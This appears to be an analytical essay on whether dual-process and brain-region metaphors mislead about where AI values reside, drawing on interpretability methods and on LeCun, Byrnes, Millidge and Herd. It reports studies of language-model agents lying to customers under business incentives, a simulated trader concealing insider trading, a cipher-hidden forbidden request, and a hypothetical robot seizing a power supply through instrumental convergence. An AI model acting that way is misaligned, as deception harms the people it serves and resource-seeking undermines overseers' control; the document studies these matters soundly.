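# Do dual-process and brain-region metaphors mislead about where AI values reside?

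## What the question means, and how a language model computes

Dual-process theories in psychology divide thinking into a fast, intuitive kind and a slow, deliberate kind. Neuroscience divides the brain into regions that contribute differently to a choice. Writers on AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, use both divisions to describe AI systems, and some also say which part of a system holds its values. Whether these metaphors mislead depends on what it means for a value to reside in part of a system, and on what parts a language model has.

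Suppose a shop's customer-service agent runs on a language model, and the shop's policy entitles a customer to a refund on the card they used. The agent has the policy and the customer's record, but its private instructions give it an incentive to keep the money in the business. It tells the customer the truth anyway. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested eighteen models on 112 cases in eight lines of business, from airline refunds to debt collection. Before each dialogue, the researchers asked the model a neutral question about what the customer was due. They scored deception only where the customer had a valid claim and the model had already answered correctly, which excludes most false statements made out of ignorance. Under a business incentive, with no instruction to lie, GPT-5.5 made no false claims, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made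 them in slightly more than half of the dialogues.

The question is where the value behind GPT-5.5's honest reply resides. "Values" here means dispositions that make an agent favour some outcomes or actions over others across many situations, so a single honest reply is weak evidence of one. Claude Sonnet 5 made false claims in under 2% of dialogues when it had only the incentive, and in more than a third when instructed to lie. GPT-5.5 made none in either condition.

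### Four readings of "where"

On one reading, the question is which training produced the disposition. In the same study, further training on dialogues picked for honesty significantly reduced false claims under incentive. This is evidence about the model's history, but it doesn't show which of the many numbers inside the network account for the change.

If the question is about representation, it is where in the model's internals researchers can detect the value. The refund study included a small pilot that looked for such a signal in two models, using a tool that Anthropic researchers developed for studying the "workspace", the small set of internal representations that a model is ready to put into words. The signal for "this customer is entitled" looked similar under honest and deceptive instructions while the models processed the customer's question, but it was lower under deceptive instructions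 at the moment of decision. The study's researchers decline to treat the signal as a belief or as a cause of the lie. The signal also concerns a fact about the case, which a model could represent without being disposed to report it.

A value's location can also mean its causal role, the place where an intervention changes the choice. Even a perfectly accurate readout cannot establish this. Testing it requires altering the inside of the model and checking whether it still tells the customer the truth.

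Finally, expression is what the model says and does. The percentages above measure expression, and most everyday talk about a model's values relies on it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) explains why expression is weaker evidence of a model's values than it seems. It re-examines a well-known experiment in which a model, playing a stock trader, acts on an insider tip and then conceals it. Rewording the system prompt substantially changed how often the model made the trade. Once the model had written something evasive, that text also became part of the input for everything it wrote next. The concealment therefore doesn't show whether it came from a prior preference or from context and a chance early choice of words. The same problem plausibly applies to honest transcripts.

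"The model's values are in its intuitive part" can therefore make four different claims, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

### Reward, value functions and two pairs of terms

The word "value" also has a technical meaning in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. A reward is the number the agent receives after a step, and a value function estimates the future reward the agent can expect from a situation. *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* gives an example of such a forecast, in which a person predicts an electric shock on seeing a certain stimulus. A component that tracks expected reward may hold a forecast of this kind, but it takes a further argument to show that the same component makes the agent favour honesty over profit.

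A model's values can also differ from what its training rewarded. When the refund researchers trained models with rewards for the company's preferred outcome, false claims under incentive did not rise beyond noise, though these were modest training runs on a few open models.

Agents can arrive at a value estimate in two ways. Model-free learning keeps a running score of how well each action has turned out. Model-based learning keeps a map of what leads to what, and works out the score when it needs one. (The "model" in these names is the learner's map of its surroundings and has nothing to do with language models.) An example adapted from *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* shows the difference:

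- Model-free: a driver turns left at a junction because turning left there has usually ended well.
- Model-based: the driver turns left because left leads to Cedar Street, and Cedar Street is where the driver wants to be.

In symbols, write Q(s, a) for the estimated value of action a in situation s. A simple model-free learner nudges the stored number towards each new result:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (result − Q(s, a)),

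where α sets the size of the nudge. A model-based learner instead computes

Q(s, a) = Σ (probability of reaching s′) × (reward on reaching s′ + best value available from s′),

summing over every situation s′ that the action might lead to. If an action has a 40% chance of reaching a situation that pays 10, that branch contributes 4, plus 40% of whatever the agent can expect afterwards. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* describes the trade: the stored score is cheap to use but goes stale when the world changes, while planning is expensive and adapts quickly.

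Psychologists distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit by experiment. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe the standard method, outcome devaluation. An animal learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food unpalatable and test whether the animal still presses when no food is delivered. If it presses less, its behaviour is goal-directed, because it depends on how much the animal wants the outcome now. If it keeps pressing even though it no longer wants the food, the behaviour is a habit. In that case, the animal's stored score for pressing no longer matches what it wants, which is a good reason not to call both of them its "values". Dolan and Dayan link model-based control with goal-directed action and model-free control with habit, though they say the two are probably ends of a spectrum.

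Dual-process theory makes a different distinction, between intuitive and deliberate processing. *Using quantitative trait in adults with ADHD to test predictions* adapts a table of their features from Evans and Stanovich (2013), *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*. Intuitive processing (Type 1, or popularly System 1) runs autonomously and does not need working memory, the limited store in which people hold and manipulate information. Deliberate processing (Type 2, or System 2) needs working memory and supports mental simulation, which is considering a possibility without taking it for fact. The table treats speed and consciousness only as typical correlates. A shop clerk uses intuition when she sees a valid receipt and says "of course", and deliberates when she checks the purchase date against the policy and imagines what the manager will say.

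In a common version of the theory, intuition supplies a default answer, which deliberation may override. *Emotion Beyond Bias* notes that careful formulations no longer equate intuition with emotion or deliberation with reason, and psychologists still dispute whether the two-way division holds. "Deliberate" and "model-based" are not synonyms, because "deliberate" concerns working memory and "model-based" concerns a map of consequences.

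### How a transformer produces a reply

Most current AI assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude, run on a kind of neural network called a transformer. Suppose the text so far is "The company owes you a". The software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. That list begins the token's residual stream, a running record that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two kinds of component, which read from the stream and add to it.

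Attention heads move information between tokens. For the current token, a head computes a "query", compares it with a "key" for each earlier token, and copies more information from the tokens whose keys match better. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of the word "bank". If "water", "mud" and "fish" appear nearby, attention heads copy in the information the network needs to treat it as a riverbank. The copied information is called a "value vector", which is a third sense of "value", unrelated to the other two.

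The other component, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on one token's stream at a time. Each of its many neurons adds up weighted inputs and, in the simplest design, passes the total on only if it exceeds a threshold. MLPs combine information and recall associations. In an idealised example from Beckmann and Queloz, one neuron responds to "Golden Gate" together with "Bridge", and its outgoing connection adds "in San Francisco" to the stream.

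Leaving out some rescaling steps, each layer therefore does this:

new stream = old stream + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP.

After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token, perhaps "refund", appends it to the text and runs the network again. Each run through the network is a single pass and yields one token.

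Within a pass, information travels only from lower layers to higher ones. As Beckmann and Queloz point out, an attention head in layer 3 can use what the layers below it computed about earlier tokens, but not what higher layers computed about them. In a standard transformer, results from higher layers can reach lower ones only through tokens the model has written. Written reasoning, the text that many models produce before their answer, therefore lets the network use its own conclusions in further computation. But each pass that produces this text uses the same layers and weights as a pass that produces an immediate answer. The labels "System 1" for the quick answer and "System 2" for the written reasoning therefore describe two ways of using one network, and it takes experiments to find out whether they behave like two systems.

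The weights are the strengths of the network's connections, and they stay fixed while the model replies. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular input. A lasting disposition to be honest must depend on the weights, since they are what persists from one conversation to the next, though it takes effect through the activations in each conversation. Training sets the weights in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token over a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant, using example dialogues and often reinforcement learning. This stage usually modifies the pretrained weights, so the architecture has no separate compartment for any values that post-training instils.

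### Why one concept spreads over many neurons

A concept such as honesty usually corresponds to a direction, which is a pattern spread over many activations, rather than to a single neuron. Each neuron usually responds to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

In a toy example, two neurons can carry three concepts. Each activation is a point on a plane, and concepts A, B and C are arrows of length 1 from the centre, 120 degrees apart. When only A is present, a reading along A's arrow gives 1, and readings along B and C give −0.5. A threshold at zero removes the negative readings, leaving only A. If A and B occur together, the reading for each drops to 0.5, so the scheme works best when few concepts are active at once. Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for vastly more directions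 that barely interfere with each other.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that superposition remains a hypothesis and that neurons can respond to several concepts for other reasons. They also warn that a direction found for a concept may be only one of several structures that represent it. This complicates the search for values, because brain-region metaphors suggest a place with a boundary, whereas a direction can involve the same neurons as thousands of unrelated directions.

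### Reading and altering the internals

Researchers have three main ways to look for something like honesty inside a language model. One is a probe, a small predictor trained to read a piece of information from the model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If a probe can distinguish true statements from false ones, the activations carry information about truth, but the model may not use that information. If a probe fails, the information may still be present. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses, and they list judging a model's alignment from probe results as an inappropriate use.

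Ablation removes or replaces chosen activations to see what the model can no longer do. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used it in *Decodability is Not Causality* to check an existing truth probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, broke its activations into 16,384 features, and ranked these twice, by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. The top hundred on each list had only twelve features in common. Removing sixteen features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers, compared with 6% for sixteen that ranked high only on the probe list and 1% for sixteen chosen at random. Removing 54 that ranked high on both flipped 27%.

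These interventions did not make the model honest. In a check on 800 statements, they changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 from "false" to "true", and accuracy did not improve. The features helped cause the model's answers but did not control its honesty, which is easy to miss from the flip rates alone.

Probe accuracy can overstate or understate how much a network's activations affect its output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the parts of the network that represent the objects, but swapping those activations no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, swapping them did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. Ablation can also miss a component's contribution. A behaviour may survive the removal of a component that contributes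 to it, because networks often carry the same information along several routes.

Activation steering adds a direction to a model's activations. In a common method described by Barez and colleagues, researchers average the activations on prompts the model refuses, subtract the average on prompts it answers, and add a multiple of the difference while the model runs. This can strongly change how often models refuse, which is good evidence that the direction influences refusal. It doesn't fully explain refusal, because the added direction may disturb other features or work through a route the model does not normally use. Beckmann and Queloz recount an extreme case in which Anthropic researchers set a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its normal maximum, and the model described itself as the bridge. The feature clearly affected the model's output, but that doesn't show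 that Claude valued the bridge before the intervention.

### Three tests for a metaphor

A loose metaphor can still be useful, so it would be unfair to reject one merely because a transformer is not a brain. Three tests seem reasonable for judging these metaphors.

A metaphor passes the existence test if the parts it names exist in the system. Someone who speaks of a model's intuitive part should be able to point to a component or process that a researcher can tell apart from the rest.

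The bundling test is whether the properties that a metaphor groups together actually occur together. Calling a process "intuitive" suggests that it is fast, automatic and inflexible, and perhaps that an agent's real motives reside there. Evans and Stanovich treat only some of the usual properties as defining even in people, so the others can be absent. If a single pass through a language model turned out to be fast but flexible, anyone who had inferred inflexibility from the label would be wrong.

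The intervention test matters most in practice. A useful metaphor helps us predict which interventions will work. If a model's honesty sits in its intuitive part, altering that part should change the refund decision whether or not the model writes out its reasoning first, and equally careful changes elsewhere should have much less effect. Even a good experimental map may fail this test. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether edits to a fact work best in the place where causal tracing locates it. Causal tracing scrambles a model's input, then restores internal activations at one place after another to find where the fact comes back. Across several kinds of edit and several editing methods, the tracing results explained at most 3.2% of the variation in success beyond what the choice of layer explained.

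## What alignment writers claim when they use these metaphors

Alignment writers use these metaphors to propose designs for future AI systems, to explain where human values come from, and to describe today's language models. Each use needs its own evidence. A design can work even if the brain works differently, and a correct theory of the brain can be false of a transformer. Several writers combine these uses in the same essay, which makes it easy to apply a conclusion about one subject to another without noticing.

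### LeCun's fixed cost module

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, set out a blueprint in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He is now trying to build something like it. In late 2025 he announced he was leaving Meta. He also began raising money for AMI Labs, Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune*. The company aims to build "world models", AI systems that understand physics and keep a persistent memory.

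Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, describe how the design's modules would choose an action:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. An actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A world model predicts the states that those actions would lead to.
4. A cost module scores the predicted states, and the actor revises its proposal to bring the score down.

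The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and stands for basic needs, such as relieving hunger and avoiding pain. The critic is trainable and forecasts what the intrinsic cost will be later on. Roughly, the actor looks for the actions that minimise

(intrinsic cost of the predicted states) + (critic's forecast of the intrinsic cost after that).

Suppose a delivery robot's battery is low. A flat battery has a high intrinsic cost, so a plan that passes a charger scores better than one that doesn't. If the robot has learned that icy hills drain the battery, the critic can lower the score of a route that leads to one before the world model has predicted the whole climb.

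LeCun also uses a dual-process metaphor. According to VentureBeat, he took its two modes of operation from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Mode 1 is reflexive and links perception directly to action, while Mode 2 is slower and uses the world model, as in the four steps above. The plans that Mode 2 finds can also be used to train a fast network to produce similar actions without planning.

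LeCun puts the agent's motives in an intrinsic cost module, not in either mode. His 2022 paper describes the module as the place "where basic behavioral drives and intrinsic motivations reside". He compares it to the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, and requires that neither learning nor outside interference can change it, so that the agent's behaviour doesn't drift. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, collects these remarks in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

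That is a clear claim about location, but it fits drives better than values such as honesty. Dawid and LeCun model the influence of culture, norms and other people as changes in the critic, so a disposition to deal fairly with customers would presumably depend on that trainable part. Some of the disposition could also end up in the fast Mode 1 network, which acts without using the cost module. That network could keep taking actions that used to have a low cost after the costs had changed, like the animal that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

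LeCun recommends building safety into the architecture. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he asks for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" and contrasts them with language models, which rely on fine-tuning.

### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes doesn't dispute that a brain-like agent would have something like an intrinsic cost module, but he objects that nobody knows what to put in it.

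Part of the trouble is instrumental convergence, which means that very different goals tend to make the same intermediate steps useful, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. LeCun's paper lists hunger, pain and curiosity among the possible drives. If hunger is a check on the battery, and the robot predicts that people might refuse to recharge it, then it has a reason to secure a power supply that they don't control. Similar reasoning applies to pain and curiosity. Byrnes argues that leaving out these three drives wouldn't solve the problem, because curiosity may be necessary for the system to learn at all, and because a useful goal like designing a better solar cell has the same side effect.

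In his paper, LeCun also suggests drives that favour people, such as a lower cost when the agent perceives joy in nearby humans. Byrnes describes how engineers might implement this. People would watch the robot's video feed and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions like whether nearby humans are experiencing joy and whether someone is praising the robot. The engineers would train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, then freeze it and install it in the cost module. Such a network might give its highest score to a room full of people strapped into beds, on a permanent heroin drip, thanking the robot for keeping the drip running. Byrnes writes that it doesn't automatically follow that the robot would try to arrange this, but he guesses that some failure of this general kind would be pretty likely.

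In this design, the frozen network must give sensible scores to situations unlike those the raters saw, and the critic must make sensible forecasts for plans unlike any the agent has tried. The planner searches for low scores, so it will tend to find whatever mistakes either makes. One reader pointed out that the module would probably read the world model's internal variables rather than raw video. Byrnes replied that he was confused about how this would work, since learning keeps changing those variables while the module is supposed to stay the same.

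LeCun only sketched the module, so Byrnes admits he is partly arguing against his own guess at the details. I think the main point still holds for any such design, because freezing the module fixes how it scores a situation but doesn't stop a planner from finding new situations that score well. LeCun's general answer to worries about alignment is that safety comes from repeated refinement, as it did for turbojets and cars. Byrnes thinks researchers should settle the motives of what would amount to a new intelligent species before they do anything else on the programme.

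### The Learning and Steering Subsystems

Byrnes uses his own two-part division of the brain both as a theory of human values and as a guide to a future kind of AI. He sets it out in an online series on "brain-like AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence that uses learning principles similar to the brain's. In the chapter *Two subsystems*, Byrnes (2026) sorts brain regions by whether they "learn from scratch", meaning that they produce useless output early in life and become useful only through experience. He calls the regions that do so the Learning Subsystem. In his view, they make up over 90% of the brain by volume and include the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum.

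The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, a name unrelated to activation steering. It runs inborn reflexes and sends the Learning Subsystem its rewards. In an example Byrnes calls oversimplified, squirrels and people have vaguely similar learning algorithms, but a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while a person's rewards high social status.

Learned habits and careful plans would both belong to the Learning Subsystem, so this is not the distinction between System 1 and System 2 under new names. Byrnes admits that his picture resembles the "triune brain", the popular theory that evolution stacked an emotional limbic system and then a rational neocortex on top of a reptilian brain. But he calls that theory "rubbish", partly because the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three layers.

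His division makes it puzzling how a hard-wired system could make anyone care about honesty. Genes can wire a detector for an expanding dark shape overhead to a mouse's escape circuit, because both are inborn. But they can't wire anything to the neurons that will come to represent honesty, debt or popularity, because no one can tell in advance which neurons those will be.

*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, explains Byrnes's answer. Its example is a scientist who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a colleague they admire. The Steering Subsystem can supply the unpleasant signal, but it has no representation of "scientist" or "admire". Byrnes therefore proposes a set of learned circuits, perhaps hundreds or thousands, called Thought Assessors. Each takes input from many neurons in the Learning Subsystem and learns to predict one signal from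 the Steering Subsystem. Connections that improve the prediction remain, and the others weaken. Eventually the mere thought of a public blunder activates the right assessor, and an inborn reaction follows.

The same mechanism would explain why babies laugh at tickling and adults at jokes. An inborn circuit produces laughter when there are slight signs of danger but the situation is basically safe, and a Thought Assessor learns which increasingly abstract situations fit that description. The essay presents this as a hypothesis whose details still need testing. (The brain evidence comes later in this report's discussion of recordings and lesions.)

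Byrnes's claim is mainly about where desires originate. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he traces all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, directly or indirectly to a reward function centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem. On his account, a goal such as getting out of debt comes from the interaction between these regions and the Learning Subsystem, which holds the concept of debt, so the finished goal wouldn't be found in the hypothalamus.

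Byrnes argues that if MuZero, a game-playing program that learns from reward and plans ahead, always received zero reward, it would emit random outputs forever and never start fighting for justice. This is convincing for a system that learns only from reward, but weaker for one that learns by imitation, since copying people who act fairly can produce fair behaviour without any reward for fairness. Byrnes himself holds that language models get most of their abilities from imitation. He also appeals to Hume's law, the principle that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. But the law concerns logical inference, so it isn't obvious that it settles how a brain comes to want something.

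The recommendation is therefore to study reward functions. Byrnes expects the code for brain-like AGI to have a slot for a reward function, which developers could fill with almost anything, including a drive to increase a company's bank balance. Human social instincts wouldn't be there by default. He points to high-functioning sociopaths, who are intelligent but seem to lack some of those instincts. Someone would have to find out how the instincts work and persuade developers to include them, or find another suitable reward function. The Asterisk essay suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts.

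Byrnes does not mean any of this as an account of ChatGPT or Claude. He writes that language models are "officially off-topic" in his series, and he regards them and reinforcement-learning agents as "profoundly different algorithm classes". Asterisk's essay similarly concedes that if sufficiently large language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety.

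### Are human values mostly words?

Beren Millidge, who works on both neuroscience and machine learning, drew heavily on Byrnes in a 2023 account of human values but emphasized a very different part of the brain. Millidge holds that human values are mainly linguistic concepts in the cortex, that people absorb them from their culture, and that they are only loosely tied to innate drives.

For example, a child hears a lot of talk about lying and telling the truth. The cortex, which learns by prediction, forms a concept of honesty because the concept helps predict what people say and do. At first, the child might understand honesty without caring about it. Then praise and blame attach reward to the concept, helped by its association with words like "good". Later, when the child wonders what to do, the cortex can generate a plan that fits "what I should do", much as a language model continues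 a prompt.

Millidge calls the last part of this process, in which a person repeatedly feeds thoughts back into their own world model, "System 2". He compares the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead, to a controller that has learned how to prompt a language model. So System 2 puts values into effect, while the concepts themselves are in the world model it prompts. On this view, culture has so much influence because people with enough food and shelter get few strong primary rewards, and something else has to take their place.

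Even Millidge's account locates values in several places: concepts, a learned reward model that scores those concepts, and habits of thought that reinforcement learning has built up. One of these can change while another stays the same. For example, people who have given up an ideology often go on judging others in the way it taught them.

Unlike Byrnes, Millidge applies the theory to language models. If people learn value concepts by predicting language, a model trained on human text should learn similar ones, and Millidge thinks current models already have. The harder task is to use reinforcement learning to make a model pursue those concepts, and then to make sure they hold up when the model or an attacker searches for loopholes. Millidge says it isn't known how far existing training achieves this, and expects many details of the theory to be wrong.

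Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, liked the project but disagreed with the conclusion. Kulveit thinks that older drives, such as the drive for social status, are still active, and that evolutionarily old processes in the body still supply important rewards. Kulveit used the image of a rider on an elephant, in which the rider is the part of the mind that talks and gives reasons. If the rider mainly tracks social norms, then an AI that learned its values from the rider would learn whatever ideas spread well, and might miss much of what people care about.

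Millidge conceded that such drives matter, both as direct rewards and because they influence which ideas spread. But people seek status by living up to whatever the people around them admire, so the same drive can produce very different behaviour in different cultures. Both writers think drives and verbal concepts interact, but they differ over which of them an AI developer could safely leave out.

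Byrnes, who also replied, saw no reason to give words a special place. He argued that many words have two meanings and people can easily value one and not the other, and that some people struggle to put their values into words. Millidge answered that he meant "linguistic" to cover abstract representations in the cortex generally, which removes part of the disagreement but makes the original claim less striking.

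In the same exchange, Byrnes used himself as an example. He thinks social drives and his circumstances led him to believe that acting with integrity is good, and he feels some motivation to do so even when he is sure he wouldn't be caught doing otherwise. This fits his theory that the motive began with innate drives. It also suggests that he has come to pursue the value for its own sake, so knowing where it came from isn't enough to know where it resides now.

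### Preferences as critic values

Seth Herd, who has built computational models of the brain, proposed a more exact location. Herd (2023), in *Human preferences as RL critic values*, suggests that a human "value" may be almost the same thing as a value in reinforcement learning, which is an estimate of discounted future reward:

V = expected (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …).

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after that, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a guaranteed reward of 10 at the third step adds 8.1. The part of a learning system that makes this estimate is the critic, and the part that chooses actions is the actor. Herd holds that the amygdala and related areas below the cortex act much like a critic. More boldly, Herd proposes that this critic also evaluates abstract ideas, so when someone says they value freedom, their concept of freedom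 triggers a release of the brain chemical dopamine.

If an AI had a critic like this, developers might be able to edit the AI's values directly. They would prompt the system to think about human flourishing, see which internal representations became active, and turn up the weights that connect those representations to the critic. Herd thinks this would be simpler than rewarding behaviour and guessing at the internal structure that results. He grants that developers would still have to choose which values to instil, and that those values could still shift later.

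A commenter replied that heroin would strongly excite most people's reward systems, yet most people don't want to take it. The commenter argued that the critic has trained the actor over a lifetime, and the actor now avoids heroin even though the critic would rate it highly. Someone who studied the critic alone would get the person's values wrong.

Herd answered that when people picture the consequences of addiction, it is the critic that scores them as terrible, so the critic still determines the decision. But this requires a world model to predict the consequences and something to bring them to mind, and Herd accepts that if the consequences never occur to someone, they may decide on the critic's positive evaluation alone. I think this is a substantial concession, because the same critic can then support opposite choices, depending on what the rest of the system gives it to evaluate. It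 is also a good reason to distinguish a value function from values in the sense of lasting dispositions.

### "System 2" as a name for written reasoning

Machine-learning researchers often apply the dual-process labels to existing language models, using System 1 for quick answers and System 2 for written reasoning. Li and colleagues (2025), for example, called their survey of reasoning models *From System 1 to System 2*.

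Researchers disagree about what counts as System 2, so the same page of written reasoning can qualify for one researcher but not for another. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, LeCun reserves "System Two" for planning with a world model, which means searching for actions that lead to a desired state. He says that a pure language model doesn't do this. If the model writes many candidate answers and a second network picks the best, he counts that as a very primitive form of search. Trappenberg, in *Position paper: Foundation models are not the brain*, compares the abilities of large language models to System 1 and associates System 2 with structural causal models, which explicitly represent what causes what.

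These labels are about how a system computes, and most people who use them make no claim about values. Herd does connect the two, in a second proposal that concerns agents built on language models. It has three parts:

- **Review:** before an agent acts, changes its memory or adopts a new subgoal, a check asks whether this would break its rules or work against its goals. A fresh copy of the model could do the checking, since it wouldn't have talked itself into the plan.
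- **Deliberation:** the agent reasons at length about what its instructions require.
- **Thought management:** the agent asks whether its current line of thought is worth pursuing.

Herd expects developers to build these anyway because they prevent expensive mistakes, and he hopes they can also serve alignment at little extra cost. His example of deliberation is a method OpenAI announced in December 2024 that trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. When a user hid a forbidden request in a cipher, the model decoded it in its reasoning, recognised that the rules applied, and refused.

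Herd expects agents to pick up habits and implicit goals from all their training, as well as explicit goals from developers and users, and he wants review to keep the explicit goals in control. His view is therefore more complicated than the claim that an agent's good values are in its System 2. He also says that System 2 is better understood as a skilled way of using System 1 repeatedly than as a separate system. This matches the transformer architecture, in which every pass uses the same weights. Herd doesn't know whether the proposal would work for a truly capable agent, and experiments would have to test whether written reasoning governs what models do.

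Herd argues in *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* (February 2026) that language models lack many of the skills people use to manage their own thinking, such as noticing that an answer needs a second look. Better skills might keep a model from taking actions it wouldn't endorse on reflection, though they would also make it more capable. Herd cites one study that compared people thinking aloud with the reasoning of 18 models on the same problems, and found that people spent much more of their effort thinking about their thinking.

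But he also believes most of these skills are automatic in people. Someone may start by telling themselves to check the logic, and after enough practice they do it without noticing. If so, some of the checking that writers attribute to System 2 has features of System 1, and a safeguard could work without appearing in the written reasoning.

### The same metaphor, different locations

| Proposal | Main use | Where it puts values | What to do |
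|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's 2022 design | Blueprint | Drives in a fixed cost module; norms in a trainable critic | Build in drives and safeguards |
| Byrnes's two subsystems | Blueprint and theory of human values | Origin in the Steering Subsystem; goals form together with learned concepts | Work out a safe reward function |
| Millidge's account | Theory of human values, extended to language models | Mainly concepts in the cortex | Train models to pursue the value concepts they learn from text |
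| Kulveit's reply | Theory of human values | Older drives as well as verbal concepts | Don't align AI only with what people say |
| Herd on critics | Theory of human values and blueprint | The critic | Edit the critic's weights |
| Herd on System 2 | Description of language-model agents and plan for future ones | Spread over training and explicit goals | Add review before actions |

These writers disagree about what the amygdala corresponds to in an AI. LeCun compares it to the part of his design that must never learn. Byrnes puts it in the Learning Subsystem, and Herd treats it as part of a critic, which learns what predicts reward. An engineer copying the amygdala's role would therefore build a frozen module if following LeCun and a trainable one if following Herd. Some other differences are only verbal. Herd thinks he and Byrnes mean roughly the same thing when one assigns the basal ganglia,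 a group of structures deep in the brain, to the actor and the other assigns them to the Thought Assessors.

The disagreement that matters most for current AI is about which systems the theories apply to. Millidge expects almost any future general AI to have a language model at its centre, which would make values learned from text the natural thing to work on. Byrnes expects language models to level off before they become dangerous enough to threaten humanity, and expects designs that rely more heavily on reinforcement learning to replace them. He told Millidge that if he shared Millidge's expectation, he would probably stop studying the hypothalamus and find something else to do.

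## The theoretical case against two systems, and the replies

In 1999 the psychologist Keith Stanovich labelled two kinds of thinking "System 1" and "System 2". He still believes in the two kinds, but he has stopped using the labels and discourages others from using them. He and Evans argue that the labels falsely suggest that each kind of thinking sits in one particular system of the mind or brain. The claim that an AI's values reside in its System 1 depends on a very similar assumption.

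### From a card puzzle to a bestseller

Dual-process theory came partly from a puzzle that Peter Wason devised. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a digit on the other. The task is to pick the cards you must turn over to test the rule that if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other. The answer is A and 7, because an A behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 3 could. About 10% of people get this right. The rest typically turn over A alone, or A and 3, the cards the rule mentions.

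When people explain a wrong choice, they appeal to the logic of the task. Evans and Stanovich know of no participant who has admitted to picking cards because the rule mentioned them. In 1975, Wason and Evans proposed that one process picks the cards and another explains the choice. So the theory has from the beginning separated the causes of people's choices from the reasons they give, which is probably part of its appeal to anyone wondering about the motives of an AI that talks.

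Later versions drew the distinction differently. In 1996, Steven Sloman distinguished associative from rule-based thinking and held that the two run in parallel, sometimes leaving a person with contradictory beliefs. Stanovich's 1999 table grouped about a dozen such theories under his two labels, and by 2004 he listed 23. With Richard West, he found that people with higher cognitive ability were more likely to give the textbook answer on many reasoning puzzles. Daniel Kahneman, first with Shane Frederick and then in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, popularised the version in which an intuitive answer comes first and deliberation may or may not intervene.

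By then the two kinds of thinking had collected a long list of opposed features, which Evans and Stanovich sort by how essential they are:

| Status | Intuitive | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Defining | Needs no working memory; runs autonomously | Needs working memory; keeps supposition apart from belief |
| Typical | Fast, parallel, high capacity | Slow, serial, limited capacity |
| Typical | Nonconscious, automatic | Conscious, controlled |
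| Typical | Associative, tied to context, biased | Rule-based, abstract, correct |
| Typical | Draws on experience; unrelated to cognitive ability | Weighs consequences; related to cognitive ability |
| Added by some two-system theories | Evolved early, similar to animal thinking, basic emotions | Evolved late, distinctively human, complex emotions |

Values are not on this list, but they are easy to add to either column. An agent's real drives seem to belong in the intuitive column because it includes basic emotions and animal origins, while its considered principles seem to belong in the deliberate column because it includes conscious control and correct answers. Both additions assume that the features in each column occur together.

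### Sixteen combinations

A mental process can need very little effort, be unconscious, be unintended, or be impossible to stop. These are four separate properties, and each needs its own test. But when an experiment shows only that a process needs very little effort, a reader who knows the list will probably assume the other three.

Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul pressed this objection in 2009, and David Melnikoff and John Bargh made it the centre of a 2018 article. Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues defended the theory in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (2018), and Melnikoff and Bargh restated the objection in reply. They argue that nobody has shown that consciousness, intention, control and efficiency (how little effort a process takes) correlate, that there are good reasons to think they don't, and that the features themselves are incoherent. They conclude that psychologists should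 give up the two-way division.

With four features that a process either has or lacks, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible combinations. In its simplest form, the theory allows two of them:

- unconscious, unintended, uncontrollable and effortless;
- conscious, intended, controllable and effortful.

The other fourteen combinations shouldn't occur. In *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles*, Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011) make the same calculation with six features and get 64 combinations, 62 of which should be empty.

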